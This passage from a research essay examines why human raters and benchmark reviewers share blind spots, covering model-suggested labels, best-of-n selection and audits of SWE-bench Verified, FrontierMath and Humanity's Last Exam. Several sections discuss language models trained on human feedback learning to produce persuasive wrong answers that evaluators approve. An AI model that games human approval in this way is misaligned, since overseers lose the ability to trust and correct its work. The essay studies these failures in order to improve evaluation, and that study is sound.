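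In that pair, the missing knowledge counts as a difference between annotators, and it produces disagreement that the team can see. If nobody in the pool had medical knowledge, the item would be hard for everyone, and the annotators would agree on the wrong label. Similarly, if everyone in a pool believes that every fourth year is a leap year, they will approve the date program even after trying dates in 1900.

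A short time limit has a similar effect. People tend to do the quick and obvious checks first, so the limit cuts off the same slow checks for everyone. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), participants with enough time judged the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of sources better than those without. The participants weren't rating model outputs, but raters who have to check an answer against its sources need the same skills.

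*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found almost no correlation (0.10) between accuracy and the time people chose to spend checking factual claims. More time may still help, because people may take longer over claims that they find difficult. But a team can't assume that the labels that took longest are the most accurate.

### Surface cues

All raters of an answer read the same words, so misleading wording can mislead them all. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) varied the length of models' explanations and how much uncertainty they expressed. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

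If raters approve an answer whenever they feel confident enough in it, longer explanations would make all of them approve more readily, so they would reject fewer right answers but approve more wrong ones.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) observed people evaluating language model outputs over several rounds. The evaluators sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness, which helped errors pass unnoticed. Even when their scores were unanimous, they explained them differently, so identical scores didn't mean they had noticed the same things. They also disagreed a good deal, which suggests that such cues don't affect everyone equally.

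In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people judged whether a language model had answered reasoning questions correctly. They generally accepted its answers, and their accuracy varied from question to question, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The study had no group that answered the questions without seeing the language model's output, so we can't tell how many of the mistakes came from the output and how many from the questions.

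Yang and colleagues name response length, presentation order and a shared interface as likely causes of correlated judgments in preference labeling. In their example, the first annotator prefers the longer of two responses, and the reviewers approve the choice because they also prefer longer responses.

### Guidelines and adjudication

A faulty guideline can lead even knowledgeable, careful raters to the same wrong label. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe et al., 2026) describes a dataset from the language-learning company Duolingo, in which annotators label short sentences by what they reveal about the speaker. Under the guideline, someone who says "My grandchildren are playing a lot" counts as an adult and as elderly, but not as a parent. Annotators who followed this rule perfectly would all agree. The rule may suit Duolingo's purposes, but anyone who used the "parent" label to count speakers with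 children would miss the grandparents.

Gao and colleagues took labels that annotators had made under broad instructions, rewrote the guideline and relabelled part of the data. For the speaker's gender, the old and new labels matched closely in Japanese and Italian (kappa above 0.9) but hardly at all in English and Chinese (below 0.1). These figures overstate the change in the whole dataset, because the team deliberately picked many sentences on which a model disagreed with the old labels. But the figures still show how much a label can depend on the instructions and on how annotators read them. If a rule is wrong, training raters to follow it more closely makes them agree more often and also make the same mistakes more often.

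Teams often settle disagreements by majority vote, by discussion or by asking a senior reviewer, and then publish only the final label. If three raters label each item in the pool from the right-hand column of the first table, where a tenth of the items are very hard, they will split on about 5% of items. The majority will be wrong on 44% of those, compared with 8% of the items where all three agree. Once the team has replaced the votes with final labels, nobody can tell which items were split, and so which labels are more likely to be wrong.

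Discussion can help. A rater who found the bug in the date program can show the other two that it miscounts the days in 1900, and they will probably change their minds. But if the other two outrank the dissenter or are more stubborn, the discussion may end in a unanimous wrong label, which looks the same in the final record as a unanimous correct one.

It can be hard to tell afterwards which cause was responsible. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), two panels of annotators rated the same items, and both panels' average ratings were reliable (0.79 and 0.83). Yet an automated judge's ratings seemed strongly validated by one panel's ratings and uncorrelated with the other's. The possible explanations all concern how the labelling was commissioned, but the data can't distinguish between them and don't show whether either panel was right.

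### Suggestions from a model

Some teams save effort by having a model propose a label, which raters then accept or correct. If all the raters see the same proposed label and it is wrong, it can lead them to make the same mistake.

Suppose that raters working alone and the model each mislabel 10% of items, and that every item is equally hard for the raters. The raters adopt the model's proposed label 60% of the time and otherwise judge for themselves. Then $\theta$, the chance that a rater mislabels an item, is 0.64 where the proposed label is wrong and 0.04 elsewhere. Each rater is still wrong on 10% of items, but agreement between two raters rises from 82% to 88.5%, and the share of items that both get wrong rises from 1% to 4.2%.

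If the model mislabelled only 2% of items, each rater's error rate would fall to 5.2%, and both raters would be wrong on about 1% of items, the same as without suggestions. More than four-fifths of these shared errors would be on items the model mislabelled.

Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, tested how GPT-4's suggestions influenced four policy experts. The experts read interviews about AI policy in India and assigned each paragraph topics from a list of 20. Each expert labelled one interview unaided and another with suggestions. Cohen's kappa between the experts' labels and the model's averaged 43.9% without suggestions and 71.5% with them. The experts also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions.

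The interviews had no answer key, so the suggestions may have reminded the experts of topics they would otherwise have missed. Choi and colleagues think the experts were anchored, meaning they stayed too close to the first answer they saw. An earlier stage of the study gives this some support. Two experts who drew up a list of topics with the help of the model's list mostly merged or deleted its entries instead of adding new ones. They ended up with 12 topics, while the two experts who worked without it had 27. After a discussion, all four agreed on a final list, which included five topics that were not on the model's list. The experts firmly defended one of these, policing and surveillance.

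Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a larger experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The workers tagged quotes from community conversations, mainly about health and vaccines in New York during the pandemic, and five people labelled each quote. The table shows how many of GPT-4's proposed tags the workers chose.

| Workers who chose the tag | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
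|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover three ways of presenting the suggestions. Unanimity was highest, at 38%, when the interface highlighted the proposed tags in advance.

The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show about the community. The majority labels gave "basing decisions on data" as a motive in four of the 200 quotes when workers saw no suggestions, and in 19 when they did. Workers who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident. They failed the basic comprehension questions about as often as the other workers, so such checks would not have alerted a team to the change.

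When Schroeder and colleagues used the workers' majority labels as an answer key, GPT-4 scored 0.47 if the workers had labeled unaided and 0.79 if they had seen its suggestions. (The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missing and superfluous tags.) Llama 3.1 went from 0.44 to 0.79 when the workers had seen its suggestions instead. The task is subjective, so these scores don't directly show that the labels got worse. But the two models scored only 0.62 against each other, so they often proposed different tags. This makes it more likely that the workers moved towards whichever model's suggestions they saw than that both models simply helped them find the right tags.

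An earlier study found much smaller effects. In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains*, Schulz, Meyer and colleagues (2019) asked experts to mark the steps of reasoning in students' written diagnoses, with or without suggestions from a small neural network. For medical texts, agreement was 0.66 among experts with suggestions and 0.63 among those without, excluding one phase in which an expert's labels were very unusual. Most of that gap existed before anyone saw a suggestion. For texts about pupils' behavioural problems, the two groups started with the same level of agreement, which was then 0.75 with suggestions and 0.69 without. South and others (2014), whom Schulz and colleagues cite, found no change in agreement when annotators used suggestions to remove identifying details from medical texts.

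The network was mediocre, and the experts accepted only just over half of its suggestions. Even so, the experts who saw the suggestions agreed with the network more than their colleagues did, by about 0.1 on the same scale. A small change in agreement between raters therefore doesn't rule out that the suggestions influenced their labels. People may defer more to a recent language model, whose suggestions usually look plausible.

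In one phase, Schulz and colleagues gave each expert a separate model trained on that person's own earlier labels. Agreement among the experts who received suggestions fell from 0.60–0.73 to 0.43 for the medical texts, and from at least 0.76 to 0.72 for the others. Schulz and colleagues attribute the drop to the personal models, which led the experts toward different labels. We would expect this if shared suggestions had been raising their agreement, though the personal models were also less accurate and the texts were new.

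Gao and colleagues had their main annotators decide on each label before seeing any model output, to avoid anchoring. Yang and colleagues show that when reviewers share a bias, asking for a fresh label can, under some conditions, be more informative than asking another person to confirm the existing one.

### Errors that survive selection

The raters described so far label a fixed set of outputs. But developers also use labels to choose outputs or train models, and this changes which errors raters see later.

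Best-of-n sampling is a simple case. A system drafts $n$ answers to a question, and a scoring model picks the draft that it expects the most raters to approve. Suppose that the scoring model predicts approval perfectly and that there are three kinds of draft:

- 70% are correct, and 80% of raters would approve them.
- 28% contain a plain error, and 10% of raters would approve them.
- 2% contain a persuasive error, and 90% of raters would approve them.

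The system then picks a persuasive error whenever there is one among the drafts.

| | 1 draft | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70.0% | 91.6% | 72.4% |
| Plain error | 28.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Persuasive error | 2.0% | 7.8% | 27.6% |
| Average approval | 61% | 80% | 83% |
| False approval rate | 15% | 84% | 90% |

Choosing among four drafts makes the answers much better. Choosing among sixteen undoes most of that gain, even though raters are most satisfied with those answers. Raters' agreement on the wrong answers wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it is 82% in every column. They mostly agree in rejecting the wrong answers when there is one draft and in approving them when there are sixteen.

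The drop in accuracy depends on the assumption that persuasive errors win more approval than correct answers. If the two won equal approval, and the system chose at random between them, the error rate would settle at about 3%. Selection would then clearly improve accuracy, but nearly all of the remaining errors would still be persuasive. Under either assumption, a team that measured its raters' false approval rate on single drafts would badly underestimate it for the selected answers.

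Ordinary testing may have a similar effect. Knight and Leveson suggest that their programs may have shared many faults partly because compilers and tests catch the unusual faults and leave the ones that reflect common misconceptions.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to AI systems that do AI safety research. Developers train such systems on human feedback, which rewards work that looks correct to the people judging it. On tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed, the remaining errors will therefore tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch, and further training could make those errors harder to spot. AI systems can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

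Bowkis and colleagues' case is theoretical, and they acknowledge that many errors in research by current models are relatively easy to catch. The case is also weaker in fields such as physics, where later results often expose mistakes. Researchers dispute whether training on human feedback has already made models' outputs more misleading. The selection argument requires only that raters miss some errors more often than others and that the system can produce the errors they miss.

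## Evidence from correctness labels

Wrong labels are easiest to study on tasks where researchers can find the right answer another way, such as by running a large set of tests on a program. They can then count how often raters are wrong. To measure how correlated the raters' errors are, researchers must also compare them item by item, and few studies publish that comparison.

### Timed raters on reading questions and programs

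Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. They recruited two groups of raters:

- 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, answered questions about passages of several thousand words. They saw two possible answers and a model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which was right.
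- Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a difficult coding problem. They could write their own tests and run the program.

The reference answers for the reading questions came from three to five people who worked without a time limit. For the programs, they came from an average of 34 tests per problem.

These raters were probably better than most. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programs, then dropped those who did badly in training, including some who simply agreed with the model. They also paid more for correct verdicts.

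The raters judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that a scoring system predicts people will approve. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two scoring models, one that imitated people's judgments of arguments about such passages and one that imitated general preference votes from a public website.

| | Reading, task-specific scoring | Reading, general scoring | Programs |
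|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong verdicts after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| False approval rate before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False approval rate after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Training raised the share of outputs that raters approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but hardly changed how many were correct. In the first column, raters ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. (The comparison is rough because Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as a rejection.)

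When individual raters have a false approval rate of 65.1%, a majority vote can raise that rate. If all the wrong answers are equally persuasive and raters judge them independently, a majority of three would approve 72% of them.

The raters kept up their effort. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions, and on the trained model's programs they spent slightly longer (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the rise in errors did not come from a few gullible people.

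The program raters seem to have missed bugs because they ran only a few simple tests. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test that the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the reference tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the reference tests, but its mistake was easier to catch because the code was clearer.

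### What the program raters agreed on

For the programs, Wen and colleagues also report that two raters' labels correlated at 0.63 with each other and at 0.49 with the reference tests. If the raters' errors had been independent, their labels would have correlated with each other at only 0.49 squared, or 0.24, so the raters agreed far more than their accuracy can explain.

Applying the three-part model of truth, shared error and individual error gives a rough idea of what they had in common:

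| Part of the variance in one rater's labels | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | $0.49^2$ | 0.24 |
| Shared by raters but not truth | $0.63 - 0.49^2$ | 0.39 |
| Individual | $1 - 0.63$ | 0.37 |

On these figures, more than half of what two raters had in common was error. Even the average rating from a very large panel would correlate with the reference tests at no more than $0.49/\sqrt{0.63}$, or about 0.62.

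Wen and colleagues did not publish this breakdown, and it depends on several assumptions. It treats the three parts as uncorrelated, which can't be strictly true of yes/no labels, and the raters as equally accurate. It also assumes 0.49 is the figure for a single rater, but Wen and colleagues don't state how many people judged each program. If they averaged several people's labels first, the share of truth in one person's label would be smaller still. Mistakes in the reference tests, however, would make the raters look less accurate than they were.

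The correlation of 0.49 also doesn't fit the error rates well. If half the programs were correct and raters misjudged correct and incorrect programs equally often, that correlation would imply wrong verdicts on about 25% of programs, but the table of results gives 31% and 46%. Wen and colleagues may have calculated the correlation on a different sample of programs, or from the raters' confidence on a five-point scale. The shares of 0.24, 0.39 and 0.37 are therefore best read as an illustration.

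To train the model, Wen and colleagues crudely simulated a rater by approving any program that passed the two simplest reference tests. These simulated labels correlated with the raters' labels at 0.59, almost as highly as another person's labels did and more highly than results from the full set of tests did. So the raters' agreement seems to have been largely about whether a program handled easy cases.

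### Was the training realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examine the study's code and argue that the training was badly flawed. They object that the experiment provides little evidence of how often ordinary training leads models to mislead people, but they don't dispute that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to do so.

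During training on the reading task, the code cut each story off after fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the shortened stories with the full ones, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened versions lacked the information needed to answer the question. The scoring models saw only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, not the story. A model without the necessary information can't learn to be right, and the scoring model can't reward it for being right, so it can only learn to sound convincing.

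When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Wen and colleagues' starting model already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

They then reran the training with the general scoring model, but let both models see the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original study it had stayed at around 50%. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept Llama 3.1, accuracy barely rose above chance, but it no longer fell as the scores went up. The original result may therefore also have depended on using Llama 2.

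The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have made them dense and hard for people to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this task or the reading task with the task-specific scoring model, partly because they had little computing power.

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that it had limited the information deliberately, because human judges often don't see everything either. But the original paper doesn't mention this choice, and real developers would try to avoid such a limit. The critique therefore seriously weakens the claim that standard training made the models more misleading, especially on the reading task.

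It does not test the human study. The raters had the full passages and still approved 65–70% of the trained models' wrong answers. This is still evidence that trained, paid and motivated people can make the same kind of mistake on most of the wrong outputs they see. The figures may not apply to outputs from a model that was given the story, because such a model would make different mistakes and be less likely to invent quotations.

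### People who already know the model's answer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, looked at a different cause of wrong verdicts, people's initial belief that the model is probably right. They truthfully told participants that a model was correct most of the time but not always. The model answered 75% of the questions correctly.

In Study 1, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered once on their own, then questioned GPT-3.5 and answered again, spending about seven minutes per question. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting the answer the model gave when asked directly.

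Participants moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. On average, the odds they gave to a wrong answer roughly doubled, while the odds they gave to a right answer rose about four and a half-fold. Each participant had one question that the model had got wrong, and only 72 of the 192 ended up with the right answer to it. In 20 of those 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Another four participants seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant.

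Half the participants first read the model's best arguments for both answers. They did better than the other half on the questions the model had got wrong, but their overall accuracy was not reliably higher (73% against 69%).

In a more encouraging earlier experiment by Bowman and others (2022), people working with a model outscored both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusted the model. This strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

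Study 2 gave people more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions each on similar topics over several weeks. Participants saw GPT-4's answer with its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without.

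After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer than before, including when it was wrong. This was also true of the second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for anything the model had said, even a statement that didn't bear on the conclusion. For example, someone checking a wrong answer about contract law might confirm that three of its four statements are true and never examine the fourth.

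The spread of the scores suggests that participants mostly got the same questions wrong. Suppose that everyone were equally able and every question equally hard. With 48 questions and 74% accuracy, luck alone would give the scores a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points. In the group without the list, it was only 4. Scores can be this similar if some questions catch nearly everyone and others hardly anyone. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the error correlation is then

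$$\varphi = 1 - \frac{0.04^2}{0.063^2} \approx 0.6$$

This is a rough calculation from published summary figures. Because the 4 is rounded, the correlation could be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7. Differences in ability would widen the spread of scores, so the true correlation might be higher, but Recchia and colleagues gave half a point for undecided answers, which narrows the spread a little. For the group with the list, whose scores had a standard deviation of 6 points, the same calculation gives only 0.1. In a statistical model of both groups' answers, questions varied about three times as much as people, which is more consistent with the higher figure.

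The model's answers may have made the scores so similar, because people who always follow the same model all get 75%. Ten further participants did the research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as the others, but their scores had a standard deviation of 12 points. Two scored higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two scored lower than nearly all of those people. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, particularly as Recchia and colleagues recruited them separately instead of assigning them at random.

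### Three approvals per problem in SWE-bench Verified

The raters in these experiments had only a few minutes or lacked specialist knowledge. Benchmark reviewers are usually experts who judge whether a question is fair and its answer key is correct. A mistake in the key affects the results of every model tested on the benchmark.

In SWE-bench, a model gets a real bug report from one of twelve open-source Python projects and has to fix the code. The fix must pass tests that the project's developers wrote. Some of these tests are unfair, for instance because they require an exact error message that the bug report never mentions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 professional developers, who had all passed an entrance test, reviewed 1,699 of the problems. Three of them reviewed each problem separately. OpenAI removed every problem in which any reviewer found a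 serious flaw, which eliminated 68.3% of them, and then chose 500 of the rest, so each of the 500 had the unanimous approval of its three reviewers.

Unanimous approval was informative. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the 500 approved problems but only 16% of the original benchmark, which implies that it solved roughly 8% of the problems that someone had objected to. Part of the gap is because the approved problems were easier. But OpenAI also found higher success rates on approved problems than on original ones of similar difficulty, as you would expect if the reviewers had removed many impossible problems.

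Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that 5–10% of the 500 problems were still flawed. Their reasons for confidence were that the projects' maintainers had accepted the original fixes and, "more crucially", that three people had reviewed every problem. They also examined 40 of the 85 problems that the five best systems had all failed, and found that 14 were invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gives about 6% of the benchmark, and including problems that only one or two systems had solved gives 10%.

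OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a much worse result. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems, and another team checked every flaw they reported. They found material flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). The most common flaw was a test that rejects correct fixes because they differ from the original fix in some detail. One test, for example, works only if the fix contains a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description doesn't mention. In another problem, the tests cover two bugs beyond the one described.

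The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited problems, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Problems with unfair tests are much more likely to be in that group. If the other 362 problems had no flaws, the rate for all 500 would be 16.4%, which is still well above the earlier estimate if the auditors were right about all 82 problems they judged flawed. The other problems may also have flaws, such as tests that accept incomplete fixes, which a model's repeated success would not reveal.

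Brand and Denain's other reason for confidence, that maintainers had accepted the original fixes, has also weakened. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers accepted only 68% of the original human-written fixes in a new review. This doesn't prove that the rest were wrong, since maintainers also care about style and may have changed their standards. But one maintainer's acceptance is evidently not very repeatable. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, although it still cites the estimate of 5–10%.

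OpenAI's February audit recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which turned out to have similar problems. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, software screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task, forming a view before they saw the software's analysis, and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1% of the benchmark. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. This estimate describes the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4%, but it leaves out any broken tasks that the screening missed.

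### Answer keys written by experts

Mathematics should be a favourable case, because a careful expert can check an answer with certainty. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a benchmark of hundreds of very hard problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Other mathematicians reviewed every problem, and further reviewers found errors in only about one in 20 of a random sample. Later, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* put the known uncorrected errors at 2% and used 10% as a cautious estimate.

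In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. The corrected version came out on June 12. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems, with 135 corrections and 12 removals.

If the 2024 reviewers had faced the same error rate, they would have agreed with their predecessors on about 95% of problems even though 42% contained errors, and would have caught only about one error in eight. The comparison is imperfect because Epoch AI had added problems in the meantime and the 2026 review may have counted smaller errors. But even if we count only the fatal errors, the reviewers would have caught just one in six or seven.

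The later reviewers had specific objections to check. A mathematician may need days to find a gap in a long solution, but much less time to confirm one that someone else has pointed out. Errors can also go unreported in public problems. The post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that the first public sample problem contained a meaningless formula that apparently nobody had reported. The problem's author confirmed the mistake but thought the problem as a whole still made sense.

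Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects, shows how a benchmark can accumulate wrong answers. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, it found that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers (±3.7 points). Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, found 18% in its own check. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to verify the answer fully. The makers had also rejected any question that leading models answered correctly. A question with a wrong answer key passes that filter easily, because a model that gives the right answer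 is marked wrong.

Other audits looked mainly at suspicious questions, so their figures are not error rates for whole benchmarks either. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a benchmark on the Islamic scholarly tradition, used a trial run with language models to select 462 questions for expert review. The experts corrected 112 of them and changed the reference answer in 78 cases, sometimes only to clarify or complete it.

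In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 medical exam questions, most of which leading models had disagreed on or failed. A second reviewer was told to defend the published answers, but 125 of the objections to them still held. Removing those questions raised each model's score by two to three points but left the ranking of the twelve models almost unchanged, so a comparison between models can be sound even when the answer key contains errors.

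The medical audit also tests agreement among models. On 94 of the questions that all twelve models got wrong according to the key, at least eight models gave the same answer. The audit upheld an objection to the key in 59 of these cases. In the other 35, if the key is right, at least eight models made the same mistake. So agreement against the key was a useful reason to recheck an answer but would have been a poor reason to change it automatically. The audit relied on a model too, which may share some of the others' mistakes.

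Some checks exclude the unanimous items. *HEART-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about how a fictional character would act in different situations, had three outside experts answer 176 of its questions without seeing the official answers. All three chose the official answer to 157 questions, and two chose it for the other 19. A fourth expert then examined only those 19 and confirmed every answer, so nobody rechecked the other 157. The right answers in this benchmark are also partly a matter of judgment.

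### Independent oversights or shared blind spots

Very few of these studies measured whether different people made mistakes on the same items. Wen and colleagues report a correlation between raters for the programs but only error rates for the reading questions. The figures from Recchia and colleagues allow the rough estimate above. The benchmark audits show that every earlier reviewer missed certain flaws, which could happen even if the reviewers' errors were independent.

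SWE-bench Verified illustrates the difficulty. Suppose that 16.4% of all the problems that passed the three reviews were flawed, as were between half and all of the rejected problems. Then 7–13% of the flawed problems got past all three reviewers. Each reviewer would have overlooked 41–51% of flawed problems if their errors were independent, but only 7–13% if they always overlooked the same flaws.

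Three more reviewers of the same kind would catch most of the remaining flaws only if reviewers' errors are independent. OpenAI published the individual reviews for all 1,699 problems, so other researchers can at least see how often reviewers disagreed about the rejected problems.

Mistakes in labels sometimes have a common cause. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used statistical patterns in models' answers to select possibly invalid questions for an expert to review. Many of the answer keys contained the same misunderstanding of "constant rate", which was that depreciation or percentage growth subtracts or adds the same amount every year. For example, a machine worth $1,000 that loses 10% of its value each year is worth $810 after two years, but this mistake gives $800. The expert also found 16 invalid questions that an earlier revision had missed.

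## Evidence from preference labels

Preference labels usually have no known correct answer to be checked against. Whether raters can agree on a label and all be wrong depends on what people take the label to measure.

### Taste, quality and correctness

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) quotes two answers to the question of which makes a better gift, a gold or a silver necklace. One uses 356 words to list factors to consider, and the other explains in 53 words that the choice depends on personal preference. Suppose five raters all prefer the short answer.

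If the label records taste, it shows only that these five people prefer the short answer. They can't be wrong about that, apart from slips such as a misclick. Other raters might prefer the list, which would limit how far the result generalizes but wouldn't make anyone's label wrong.

If the label stands for quality, it means the short answer is better by some standard other than the raters' own preference, such as how much it helps the person who asked. All five raters could be wrong by that standard. They may have chosen the short answer because they had forty more pairs to label, even though someone shopping for a gift would have used the list.

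A preference label can also be meant to show which output is correct. Suppose raters compare two programs that count days, and they all prefer the one with tidier code. If that program miscounts the days in 1900 and the other doesn't, all the raters chose the wrong label.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. The label alone doesn't show which meaning a rater had in mind. A rater who always takes it to mean "informative" will pass any test of consistency. If all the raters in a pool take it that way, they will also agree with one another, even if the team wanted to know which answers were supportive.

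Some labels don't even reflect a stable taste. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings on a 100-point scale, one rater gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in PRISM where one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these cases, the two scores were at least 15 points apart.

### Disagreement as information

Researchers should expect raters to disagree about taste, and some treat that disagreement as information rather than noise. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that the meaning of disagreement depends on the task. If raters count how often the name Susan appears in a document, there is one right answer, so disagreement means that someone has miscounted. But raters judging whether a remark is sexist have to draw on their own experience and beliefs,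 so the spread of their labels is a result worth reporting.

Kraus and Kroll also give a cautionary example from research on television violence. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, concentrated so hard on getting its coders to agree that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Although the coders agreed well, few viewers would have grouped the two shows together.

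Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets of preference labels, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters favoured different answers, and at least one rater had more than a slight preference, on 39% of all pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The table shows some of the causes the researchers identified in samples of these disagreements. One disagreement can have several causes.

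| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual tastes, not their mistakes. However, they inferred the causes from the answers and didn't interview the raters. It would be hard to distinguish someone who chose the longer answer because it looked more accurate from someone who enjoys detail.

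If disagreement between raters is informative, low agreement is no reason to throw preference labels away. High agreement may only mean that the raters are very alike, or that strict instructions left no room for personal taste. Training can lose the information about disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to predict preferences favoured one answer about as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed.

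Amidei and colleagues suggest also checking whether raters' scores rise and fall together, which allows for one rater being stricter than another. This treats legitimate differences between raters more fairly, but it is no better at detecting errors they share.

Some disagreement is noise, as with the rater who couldn't settle on a score for the greeting. Repeated ratings by the same people can separate this noise from differences in taste.

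### Factual errors and assertive answers

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how well overall scores reflect specific errors. They collected 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models and the rest by people. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten types of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. A different group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The separation mattered because people who had just looked for errors gave overall scores that followed the errors more closely.

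Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it the most. Factual errors and errors in repeating information from the request lowered it much less.

The raters who gave overall scores weren't necessarily making a mistake. Their instructions were to imagine being the user and rate how happy they would be with the answer, which is different from rating its accuracy. A second experiment showed that the crowdworkers who checked for errors missed many of them, so the estimate is also rough.

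In that experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers again looked for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
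|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers got the order backwards. They found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which had the most, and the most errors in the cautious answers, which had the fewest. (Cautious answers were shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.)

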